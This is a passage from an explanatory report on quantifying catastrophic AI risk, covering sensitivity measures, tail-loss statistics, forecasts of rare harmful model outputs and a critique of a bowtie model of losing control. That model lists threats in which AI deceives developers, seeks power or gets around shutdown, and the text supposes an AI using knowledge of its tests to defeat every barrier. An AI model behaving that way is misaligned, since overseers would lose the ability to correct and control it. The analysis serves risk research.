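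Sobol indices become unreliable when a few extreme results dominate the variance. If 9,999 simulated losses have a standard deviation of $20 million and one more loss is $10 billion, that one result supplies about 96% of the variance, because variance squares each result's distance from the mean. The indices then mostly reflect whichever inputs happened to be extreme in that draw, and another simulation could produce a different ranking of the inputs.

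More draws help as long as the variance is finite. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) measured how lopsided the distribution of the index estimates was when the results were highly skewed. For results with a skewness of 6.3, close to that of the invented example, 1,000 draws were enough to make it only mildly lopsided, but a skewness of 63 required 100,000 draws.

If the variance of the loss is infinite, no number of draws is enough to estimate a Sobol index. The variance is infinite when the probability of exceeding a loss keeps falling by less than a factor of four each time the loss doubles. The index is then infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined, but software still prints a number because any finite set of draws has a finite variance. SaferAI's distributions all have upper limits, so their variance is finite, but Sobol indices for its models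 would depend heavily on the highest values the experts considered plausible.

A common remedy is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, so the interactions vanish and the shares in the last column of the table add up to 100%. But the shares then describe what drives the logarithm of the loss, where going from $1 million to $10 million counts as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. A government that has to pay for the damage would want to know what drives the loss in dollars, and *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019) warns that results for a transformed output can't always be converted back.

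### Shifts in the whole distribution

Borgonovo's delta doesn't use the variance at all. The analyst fixes one input at some value and compares the new distribution of results with the original one. Half the area between the two curves measures the shift, which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Delta is the average shift over all plausible values of the input:

*δ*ᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |*p*(*y*) − *p*(*y* | *X*ᵢ)| d*y* ]

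Here *p*(*y*) is the original distribution and *p*(*y* | *X*ᵢ) is the distribution with the input fixed. A delta of 0.3 means that learning the input's true value would change the probability of any particular outcome, such as a loss above $50 million, by an average of at most 30 percentage points.

In the invented example, delta is about 0.31 for damage, 0.21 for the success rate, 0.15 for attackers and 0.04 for attempts. These values are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1. Delta is defined even if the variance is infinite, and it stays the same if the analyst takes logarithms.

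Delta also works when the inputs depend on each other, which the standard methods of estimating Sobol indices can't handle, as *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) points out. This matters for SaferAI's models because each round of the simulation takes all its inputs from the same expert. If one expert gives high numbers for everything, a very high number of attackers tends to come with high damage. The delta for the number of attackers then includes some of the effect of damage.

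SaferAI calculated delta for each factor, scenario and level of AI. It found that no single factor was enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and concluded that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The finding doesn't support that conclusion. In the invented example, no input explains the distribution on its own either, since fixing the damage still leaves the top of the 90% range at 10 times the bottom, down from 26 times. Yet damage matters far more than attempts. A safer conclusion is that research into a single factor won't make SaferAI's estimates precise.

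Delta and the Sobol indices can rank inputs differently. In the model of how materials deform, one input explained about 70% of the variance. Delta put the top three inputs closer together and reversed the Sobol order of the second and third. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) discusses a heavy-tailed example where the total Sobol index ranks two inputs equally, but measures that compare whole distributions rank one higher.

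Sensitivity measures are also likely to disagree near a threshold. In *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, Chen and Li (2024) calculated four measures, including Sobol indices and delta, for a forest fire model in which wind affects the fire's speed only above 5 km/h. This abrupt change didn't complicate the results when the wind was clearly below or above the threshold, but the four measures ranked the inputs differently when the wind could have been on either side. AI risk may have similar thresholds, as in SaferAI's scenario for the major electricity supplier.

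Delta, however, barely responds to inputs that affect only rare events. In an earlier example, 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $100,000 each and the remaining one cost $90.1 million. Suppose an uncertain input determines only whether that rare loss is about $90 million or $900 million. Its delta for the damage from a single successful attack can't exceed 0.01, because 99% of the results stay the same, even though the higher loss raises the average damage per successful attack from about $1 million to about $9 million.

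Someone who mainly worries about large losses can measure how much each input affects the upper end of the result, and *Quantile based global sensitivity measures* (2016) proposes indices for this purpose. A simpler method is to fix one input at a time at its middle value and see how far the upper end falls. In the invented example, the result has a 5% chance of exceeding $193 million. Fixing the damage lowers that figure to $120 million, fixing the success rate to $148 million, fixing attackers to $166 million and fixing attempts to $191 million. This method comes closest to how Murray and colleagues recommend using sensitivity analysis.

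### Comparing differently built models

All of these measures vary the model's input values and keep its structure fixed, though the structure can matter more. In Gan's model of two rival countries, the same 24-month pause left a risk of either 7% or 79%, depending on when the danger ends.

A different structure can also change an attribution. In the Shapley example, the success rate accounted for 65% of the increase and the number of attackers for 24%. If the extra attackers came only because attacks had become easier, a safeguard that restored the old success rate would also drive them away. It would remove 89% of the increase on the logarithmic scale, so an analyst who looked only at the shares would undervalue it.

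Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper largely agreed that the field will need several models. Different decisions may need different models, and comparing models can reveal which structural assumptions matter. For example, SaferAI's models follow an attack step by step and leave out new defences, while the Berkeley group's networks can include defences explicitly. If versions of the two approaches gave similar estimates for the same attack, leaving out new defences would be less worrying. The comparison takes some work because the two approaches estimate different quantities.

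Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but models of catastrophic AI risk have no such record, so their weights would be matters of opinion. If one model estimates a loss of $20 million and another $200 million, an average of $110 million hides the disagreement. Publishing both figures and the assumption that explains the difference would be more useful.

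Two models can disagree about the size of the risk and still rank safeguards in the same order. Jackson and colleagues consider this a good sign, and argue that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. Here is an invented case:

| Safeguard | Yearly loss prevented, model A | Yearly loss prevented, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $6 million | $60 million |
| Account monitoring | $4 million | $40 million |
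| Stricter refusals | $1 million | $10 million |

If the safeguards cost the same and the developer can afford only one, identity checks rank first in both models. But if identity checks cost $8 million a year, they are worth the money only under model B. The ranking also doesn't show whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but that enforcing a risk threshold may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates.

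The two risk models might also agree because they share a mistake. If both assume that people who fail an identity check give up, both will rank identity checks first. But if most of those people can switch to another AI model, the checks will prevent much less harm than either risk model predicts.

### Stable results can be wrong

Since modellers can't compare their estimates with actual catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest sensitivity analysis as a partial test of quality. If a large change in one input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent. They state that passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a model represents real risk accurately. Some models would fail because their conclusions change a lot across plausible inputs.

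A model can pass because its ranges are too narrow or because its experts all share a wrong belief. It can also leave something out, as the $20 million estimate leaves out the attack on a software supplier described earlier. Shapley values, Sobol indices and delta cover only the inputs in the model, so none of them would reveal the omission.

Testing one part of a model against new evidence can expose errors that sensitivity analysis misses. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of trials that measure how much AI helps people, before adding those results to the model. Such a comparison can show that estimates were too high, as in the laboratory trial described earlier, where far fewer novices succeeded than forecasters had expected.

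## Measures of extreme loss

Most estimates so far have been expected losses, which average over good and bad years. Someone who has to hold a reserve for a bad year, or decide whether a disaster is likely enough to forbid a release, needs other measures. Finance and insurance use several such measures, which can give very different impressions of the same AI system.

### Measuring a year's losses

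In an earlier example, about 20 attacks succeed each year. Of every 100 successes, 99 cost $100,000 each and one costs $90.1 million, so the expected loss is $20 million a year.

Let *L* be the total loss in a year. The exceedance probability is the chance that *L* passes a stated size *x*:

EP(*x*) = P(*L* > *x*)

In the example, losses pass $50 million only in a year with at least one of the large losses, and the probability of that is 18%. A plot of EP(*x*) for every *x* is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, and the area under it is the expected loss:

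E[*L*] = ∫ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*, from zero to infinity

The return period of a loss is 1/EP(*x*), the average number of years between years with a loss that large. For $50 million it is about 5.5 years. The term is easy to misread because a "100-year loss" has a 1% chance of happening each year, and so about a 10% chance of happening within ten years. The calculation also relies on the annual probability staying the same. If the 1% doubled every year, the chance of at least one such loss within five years would be 28% instead of 5%. Because AI systems change quickly, a probability for a particular year is usually clearer.

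For value at risk (VaR), the analyst chooses a probability and works out the loss. The 95% VaR is the loss that a year has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. For any level *q*,

VaR(*q*) = smallest *ℓ* for which P(*L* ≤ *ℓ*) ≥ *q*

In the example, the 95% VaR is about $92 million. VaR depends heavily on the chosen level here, rising from about $3 million at 80% to about $92 million at 85%.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases. It averages VaR over all levels from *q* upwards:

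ES(*q*) = [1/(1 − *q*)] ∫ VaR(*u*) d*u*, from *u* = *q* to 1

The 95% ES in the example is about $126 million, because the worst 5% of years include some with two or more large losses.

Laidi, Rassoul and Ould Rouis (2020) list the standard objections to VaR in *Improved Estimator of the Conditional Tail Expectation*. VaR contains no information about losses beyond the chosen level, and the VaR of a combined risk can be larger than the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two AI services each have a 4% chance of causing a $100 million loss in a year, independently of each other, and otherwise cause no loss. The 95% VaR of each service is zero. The chance that at least one of them causes a loss is 7.8%, so their combined 95% VaR is $100 million. A regulator who added the companies' separate figures would get zero. ES doesn't have this problem. The 95% ES is $80 million for each service and about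 $103 million for both together, which is less than the $160 million sum of the separate figures.

### Two distributions with the same average

The difference between VaR and ES is largest for heavy-tailed losses. A common model for them is the Pareto distribution, in which the damage *X* from one attack satisfies

P(*X* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)ᵃ for every *x* above *m*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. Each time the loss doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by a factor of 8 if the index is 3, but only by a factor of 2.3 if it is 1.2. The other measures follow from the formula:

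mean = *a* × *m* / (*a* − 1)

VaR(*q*) = *m* / (1 − *q*)^(1/*a*)

ES(*q*) = VaR(*q*) × *a* / (*a* − 1)

The table compares two invented distributions of damage per successful attack, both with a mean of $1 million.

| Measure | Tail index 3 | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $840,000 | $297,000 |
| Mean | $1 million | $1 million |
| 95% VaR | $1.81 million | $2.02 million |
| 95% ES | $2.7 million | $12.1 million |
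| Share of expected loss from the worst 5% of attacks | 14% | 61% |
| Chance that an attack costs over $100 million | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 2,200 |

The two distributions look almost the same from their means and 95% VaRs alone. But with 20 successful attacks a year, the return period of a $100 million attack is about 170,000 years under the first distribution and 108 years under the second.

The tail also affects which safeguards are worth buying. A monitor that stops every ordinary attack but misses the worst 5% would prevent 86% of the expected loss at index 3 and only 39% at index 1.2. Experience is a poor guide to which index applies. A record of 20 attacks has a 36% chance of including none of the worst 5%. At index 1.2, an analyst with such a record would have seen none of the attacks that make up most of the expected loss, and the typical attack would appear to cause a smaller loss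 than at index 3.

### When the expected loss is infinite

At a tail index of 1, a loss twice as large is half as likely. Each doubling of the loss adds the same amount to the average, and since losses have no upper limit in this model, the average is infinite. Below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before. In both cases ES is also infinite, because it averages over the same tail, but VaR and exceedance probabilities remain finite.

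Actual losses can't be infinite, because the world economy is finite. An analyst can therefore put a ceiling on losses and get a finite average, but the choice of ceiling may then determine that average. For example, suppose the index is 0.8, the smallest loss is $100,000 (both invented), and every loss above the ceiling is counted as equal to it. The average is then $2.8 million with a ceiling of $1 billion, $12 million with a ceiling of $1 trillion and $31 million with a ceiling of $100 trillion. The 95% VaR is $4.2 million in all three cases. Incident data can't help an analyst choose the ceiling, because no incident has come near the higher ones.

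If the tail index could plausibly be 1 or lower, a single expected loss is a poor headline figure. The probabilities of exceeding several loss sizes, such as $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, would be more informative, perhaps along with the loss from a specified severe scenario, a measure insurers use. An analyst who still wants to publish an average should state the ceiling on losses next to it.

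Losses such as human extinction pose a different problem, because people disagree about how to value them in money. Suppose an analyst values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. Extinction then costs $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it adds $80 billion to the expected loss, 4,000 times the $20 million from cyberattacks in the example. Someone who also counts future generations would get a far higher figure, and someone who refuses to put a money value on extinction would have no figure at all. The total therefore depends more on the valuation than on anything known about AI.

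Exceedance probabilities avoid most of this disagreement. People can include extinction in the chance of more than a million deaths as long as they agree that it is worse than a million deaths, even if they disagree about how much worse. A report can also list the probability of extinction separately, without assigning it a size, much as Gan's model gives only a probability of catastrophe. VaR would be a bad choice here. If the chance of extinction rises from zero to 1% and ordinary losses stay the same, the 95% VaR rises only to about the old 96% VaR, however bad extinction is.

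### Estimating a tail from few losses

So far the analyst has known the distribution, but nobody has a long record of extreme losses from AI. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of events larger than most or all of those in the data. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, explain its main result and use it to train AI systems to avoid rare, very large costs. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

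P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* stretches the curve, and the shape *ξ* controls how heavy the tail is. A positive *ξ* equals one divided by the tail index. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential decline, and when *ξ* is negative, losses have an upper limit.

The analyst picks a threshold *u*, subtracts it from every loss above it, and finds the *ξ* and *σ* that best fit those excesses. The expected shortfall is then approximately

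ES(*q*) = *u* + [*σ*/(1 − *ξ*)] × [1 + (*s*^*ξ* − 1)/*ξ*]

where *s* is the share of losses above the threshold divided by 1 − *q*. The formula works only for *ξ* below 1, since the average is infinite from there on.

In an invented example, an analyst has 1,000 recorded losses, of which 50 are above a threshold of $10 million, and estimates *ξ* at 0.5 and *σ* at $8 million. The 99% ES is about $66 million. But with only 50 excesses, *ξ* could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. If *σ* is held at $8 million, the ES is $34 million when *ξ* is 0.1 and $380 million when it is 0.9. A lower threshold would provide more excesses and narrow the range, but it could bias the estimate because the theory applies only to the far tail. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold automatically with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. Their software also keeps *ξ* from getting too close to 1, so that the estimate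 doesn't become extremely large. That is reasonable for training, but in a risk estimate it would rule out the most worrying possibility, a very heavy tail, by assumption.

Laidi and colleagues tested two ways of estimating ES on simulated losses with an index of 1.5 or 1.75. In one test, the true 95% ES was 22.0, but an older method gave an average of 16.1 with 250 losses and 17.2 with 2,000. For another distribution with the same index, the older method was too high, giving 24.1 when the true value was 21.9. Their improved method came closer every time. The typical errors in the tables are almost identical to the error of the average estimate, which would mean that 1,000 separate samples gave nearly the same answer. That seems implausible for losses with infinite variance, so single estimates may miss by more than these figures suggest.

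Few AI risks have close to 250 recorded losses, let alone 2,000. For now, extreme value theory is easier to apply to things that researchers can measure thousands of times, such as a model's answers.

### Borrowing a tail

An analyst with no data on extreme failures can borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls the result a "lookalike" distribution. One version starts with a known distribution, such as the delays caused by ordinary warehouse robots, and adds a small chance *ε* of a heavy-tailed loss:

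*F*(*t*) = (1 − *ε*) × *F*(known) + *ε* × *F*(heavy)

Each *F*(*t*) is the probability that the loss is at most *t*. Experts choose *ε* and the shape of the heavy tail, and revise them as incidents accumulate.

Perrier demonstrates the method on a hypothetical delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. AI improves each stage on average but adds a small chance of a serious failure. All inputs are assumptions, and the results come only from simulation. The losses below are in arbitrary units of cost or time.

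| | Mean loss | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| AI in the warehouse only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| AI in all three stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |

AI in all three stages looks better than no AI on the mean and the VaR, but it has the highest ES in the table. The example shows how VaR can mislead, but it isn't evidence that AI makes losses heavy-tailed, because Perrier built the heavy tails into the model. In a second simulation, the business moves between states such as normal operation and major failure. There, full use of AI is worse on every measure, with VaR rising from 91 to 167. Whether AI raises or lowers the mean and the VaR therefore depends on the structure of the model.

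At least one of the borrowed tails also looks too mild. Ordinary forecasting errors with AI have a standard deviation of 10, while the supposedly extreme errors average only 3.7. Small changes to a heavier tail can matter much more. Suppose the losses from one attack in 100 follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.2 and a mean of $50 million. Lowering the index to 1.1, with the same smallest loss, raises that mean to $92 million. A handful of incidents could never be enough to tell which index is right.

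In a second paper, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) argues that sudden jumps in what AI systems do could produce heavy tails. In the paper's model, some quantity, such as the compute used in training, varies at random around a critical value. The loss is zero below that value, but above it the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large. Perrier concludes that the chance of a huge loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the critical value, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

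The argument is purely mathematical, with no data or simulation, and the proof is inconsistent. It first assumes that losses are larger the closer the varying quantity is to the critical value, then uses a formula in which losses are larger the further the quantity is beyond it. Under the second assumption, the tail is heavy only if the quantity is itself heavy-tailed. If the quantity follows a bell curve and the loss grows in proportion to the overshoot, huge losses are extremely rare. The first assumption can produce a Pareto tail, but it implies that barely crossing the critical value is worse than crossing it by a wide margin, which is hard to justify for AI. The proof therefore doesn't establish that jumps in capability make losses heavy-tailed, though they may well do so.

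### From a small test to billions of queries

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users then send it billions, so a test can miss rare harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so two models that look equally safe in a standard test can differ when people ask repeatedly. The 74% may be somewhat too high because an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and a judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests.

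Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast rare unwanted behaviours before anyone has seen them. For each test query, they measure *p*, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, which can be measurable even when it is tiny. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. In the tail, scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, so they extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of queries.

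For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (invented figures). Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

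In the main test, a language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be, for two Claude models and the base versions of both. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The new method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

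Almost three quarters of the forecasts were useful, but if the 72% and the factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method did better at forecasting the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries gets the harmful answer, where the average error was a factor of about 20.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and their test queries always came from the same source as the queries they were forecasting. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Attackers also change their queries when they learn what works, and the test didn't include this.

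Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low, although it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

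Jones and colleagues identify two causes of forecasts that are too low. The true tail may curve upwards, so that a straight line falls below it. The sample may also miss a rare and especially dangerous kind of query. If one query in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including one, while a million queries from users would include about ten. No method of drawing the line can correct for a kind of query that the test didn't include. Random error, by contrast, makes the forecasts too high on average, which may be why the researchers saw more overestimates than underestimates.

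Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this training reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, the median improvement for one small model was only 3.3-fold, so the approach is promising but far from a solution.

Any such probability also depends on which prompts the researchers assume people will send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the exceedance probability of one severe behaviour, excessive use of computing resources, in 12 models. The results varied substantially between models and between assumed sets of prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An analyst who uses one of these forecasts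 in a risk model should therefore vary the mix of prompts too. The forecast covers only how often harmful answers appear, so the analyst needs a separate estimate of the damage each one does.

### A bad year or a bad average

Analysts can calculate VaR and ES either for chance variation between years or for epistemic uncertainty about the average yearly loss, and the results can be very different. In the example with the rare $90.1 million losses, an analyst who was certain of every input would be certain that the average is $20 million. The 95% VaR for the average would then be $20 million, but losses would still exceed about $92 million in one year out of 20. Likewise, the 5% chance of an expected loss above $80 million in the simulation described at the start doesn't mean that losses exceed $80 million in one year out of 20.

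To estimate the chance of a bad year, an analyst has to combine the variation between years with the uncertainty about the average. If the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, the overall chance for next year is 2%. Publishing both possibilities along with the 2% shows the reader how much the estimate might change with better evidence.

The curves in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* show uncertainty about the average. In almost all of the nine scenarios, they become wider and flatter as AI capability rises from the baseline to the state-of-the-art setting and then to saturation. SaferAI interprets this as a rise in tail risk, but doubling every estimate would also widen a curve without changing its shape.

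A better test adjusts for scale. For ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, SaferAI subtracted the median from each distribution and divided by the width of its middle half. After this adjustment, the tails of the human experts' estimates still grew heavier as capability rose, although none is heavy in the strict sense because all the inputs have upper limits. SaferAI attributes this growth to experts being less sure about capabilities that nobody has observed yet, which fits what the experts said in discussion.

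The simulated experts' tails showed no such pattern. Their uncertainty was similar at all three levels, and lowest at the state-of-the-art setting. The human experts' distribution was also much more skewed than the simulated experts', with a mean above its 75th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, that happens only if the top of the 90% range is more than 80 times the bottom. The other eight scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts, so their curves probably understate how much worse than expected the average loss could be.

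Because SaferAI's simulation leaves out variation between years, none of the nine models gives the chance of an extreme year. SaferAI thinks damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed and that such tails are hard to judge by intuition. It also suggests decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount over an expected loss.

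## Why calculated ranges can be too narrow

SaferAI's simulated experts gave narrower ranges than its human experts, so the width of a risk estimate depends partly on who supplies the numbers. It also depends on how the model combines them. A June 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, is a useful example because it lists its inputs. It puts the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is only about three percentage points wide, even though the inputs are judgements and nobody can yet check the result against outcomes. Expert estimates in a survey the preprint cites range from 10% to 80%.

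### A bowtie model of losing control

A bowtie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre, in this case the loss of control. The left side shows six threats that could cause it, each with barriers that might stop it. The right side shows the possible consequences, with barriers that might limit the damage. For each threat, the modellers multiply the chance that it arises by the chance that each of its barriers fails. They then add the six results.

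| Threat | Chance that it arises (low, most likely, high) | Most likely chance that each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 10%, 15%, 20% | Containment 60%, limits on compute 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 12%, 18%, 25% | Safety tests 50%, international governance 55%, limits on compute 40% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 15%, 20%, 30% | Corrigibility training 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
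| AI locks in the wrong values | 8%, 12%, 18% | Value updates 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI gets around shutdown | 10%, 14%, 20% | Hardware failsafe 65%, kill switches 60%, limits on compute 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 5%, 10%, 15% | Access control 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Alignment techniques aim to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and corrigibility training teaches it to accept correction. The contributions, calculated here from the most likely values, add up to about 12.4%. The simulated figure is slightly higher because several threat ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

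The modellers took their values from papers, books and surveys, but often had to infer them. For containment, one source is a discussion of role-playing experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to persuade a human guard to release it. The modellers gave every barrier a range of ten percentage points either side of its most likely value, regardless of how strong the evidence was.

Each input has a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. The simulation drew all the inputs 1,000 times and recorded the total each time. More runs would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely but wouldn't make it wider.

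### Why the interval is so narrow

The simulation draws every input independently, so a high value for one threat usually coincides with average or low values for others. These highs and lows partly cancel when the model adds the six paths. Each path has a standard deviation of 20% to 24% of its mean, but the total's standard deviation is only about 9% of its mean.

In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, setting all six threat rates to their lowest values at once gives a total of 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gives 17.9%. Varying the alignment techniques in the same way gives totals of 11.5% to 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each change the total by about 5% to 6% of its value in either direction, and access control changes it by about 4%.

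The range from 8.2% to 17.9% uses the extreme ends of the inputs, so it isn't directly comparable with a 90% interval. The next table makes a fairer comparison by moving inputs together between their own 5th and 95th percentiles. (The last two rows are calculated from the listed ranges and don't appear in the preprint.)

| Assumption | 90% interval for loss of control |
|---|---|
| All inputs vary independently (as published) | 11.3% to 14.4% |
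| The six threat rates move together, barriers stay at their middle values | 9.6% to 16.4% |
| All threat rates and barrier failure rates move together | 6.4% to 23.5% |

Treating the inputs as independent is hard to defend, although they are almost certainly not perfectly correlated either. All six threats depend on how capable AI becomes. Alignment techniques appear under three of the threats, and the simulation draws their failure rate separately for each. In one run they might fail 37% of the time against one threat and 53% against another. Some difference is plausible, but if the modellers are too optimistic about alignment techniques in general, they are probably too optimistic about them for all three threats.

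Barriers can also fail together, which changes the central estimate as well as the interval. An AI that deceives its developers has a 13.5% chance (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45) of getting past all three barriers if they fail independently. But if the AI understands how its developers test it, it might use that knowledge to get past all three. In the worst case, the other two barriers fail whenever the most reliable one does, which happens 45% of the time. That path then contributes 9% to the total instead of 2.7%. Making the same assumption for all six threats raises the total from about 12% to about 38%, far outside the published interval.

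The modellers acknowledge that correlated failures could make their estimate too low, but they also present the narrow interval as a sign of consistency. The interval shows only that the same assumptions keep producing similar answers. They also note that 12.8% agrees with recent expert estimates, but this is weak support because they based many of the inputs on estimates from the same experts.

### An expected severity of 1.85

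The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, which sounds mild. Yet the six consequences have ratings from 7 for societal and economic breakdown to 10 for human extinction or permanent disempowerment. According to the abstract, 1.85 is the expected severity if humans lose control. The formula in the methods section gives something else:

expected severity = sum of [P(loss of control) × P(all barriers against the consequence fail) × severity rating]

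The published average severity of 1.85 is not conditional on loss of control, although the abstract describes it that way. It includes the futures in which humans keep control and the severity is zero. The listed inputs confirm this, since the sum over the six consequences is about 14.1 without the first factor. Multiplying that sum by the first factor, 12.8%, gives 1.8, which is close to the published figure.

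The conditional figure of 14.1 is also hard to interpret because it is above the top of the scale, which is possible because several consequences can happen at once. Given a loss of control, the inputs imply that 1.6 of the six consequences occur on average, with an average rating of 8.7. If the consequences are independent, there is an 85% chance of at least one. The modellers conclude that the barriers catch about 75% of the potential harm, but they base this on comparing 1.85 with ratings that apply only after control is lost.

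The interval for severity, 1.75 to 1.96, looks too narrow as well. It extends about 6% on either side of the central value, compared with about 12% for loss of control. Multiplying an uncertain probability by other independent uncertain numbers should widen the relative range. The published interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty about whether control is lost at all.

### Correlated inputs

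A modeller who drops the assumption of independence has many relationships between inputs to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs and one with ten inputs has 45. The left side of the bowtie has 23 inputs and therefore 253 pairs. Some relationships are easy to anticipate, such as that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

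If the modeller knows why two inputs move together, the simplest solution is to add the common cause to the model. For example, an attacker's skill might affect several steps of an attack, so the simulation can draw the skill first and then draw each step's success rate based on it. Murray and colleagues recommend this approach, and suggest copulas when nobody can identify the cause.

A copula is a function that describes how inputs move together and leaves each input's own distribution unchanged. For inputs with cumulative distributions *F*₁ to *F*ₙ, the joint distribution is

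*F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *C*(*F*₁(*x*₁), …, *F*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

where *C* is the copula. In a simulation with a Gaussian copula, the computer first draws a set of correlated numbers from bell curves. It converts each number to a percentile and then looks up that percentile in the distribution of the corresponding input. If the two draws for a pair of threats are at the 90th and 85th percentiles, both threats get high rates in that run.

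The modeller still has to choose a type of copula, and the choice matters most for extreme results. Perrier's options include Gaussian, t, Clayton and Gumbel copulas. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. With a Gaussian copula, when one input is in its top 5%, the other is also in its top 5% about 24% of the time. For the top 0.1%, that share falls to about 5%. With a t copula with four degrees of freedom, it never falls below about 25%, however extreme the values. The two copulas are hard to tell apart using data on ordinary events, but they give very different chances of everything going wrong at once.

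Touzet and colleagues consider copulas useful for modelling correlated failures across several AI agents. SaferAI decided against using them in its cyberattack models for simplicity, although drawing all the factors from one expert at a time preserves some of the correlation. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling the links between inputs explicitly can add so many uncertain numbers that it defeats the purpose. An alternative that takes little extra work is to run the model twice, once with independent inputs and once with inputs that move together, and publish both ranges.

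### Distributions with hard limits

A simulation cannot draw a value that its input distributions exclude. In the bowtie model, the chance that people misuse AI as a weapon is capped at 15%. With every input at its maximum, the total is 30%, so the model assigns zero probability to any higher figure. The survey with estimates up to 80% suggests that some experts disagree.

Triangular distributions also shrink a range if the modeller misreads what an expert meant. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a probability lies between 10% and 20%, and the modeller uses those two values as the minimum and maximum of a symmetric triangular distribution. The simulation then draws 90% of its values between 11.6% and 18.4%, a range about two thirds as wide as the expert intended.

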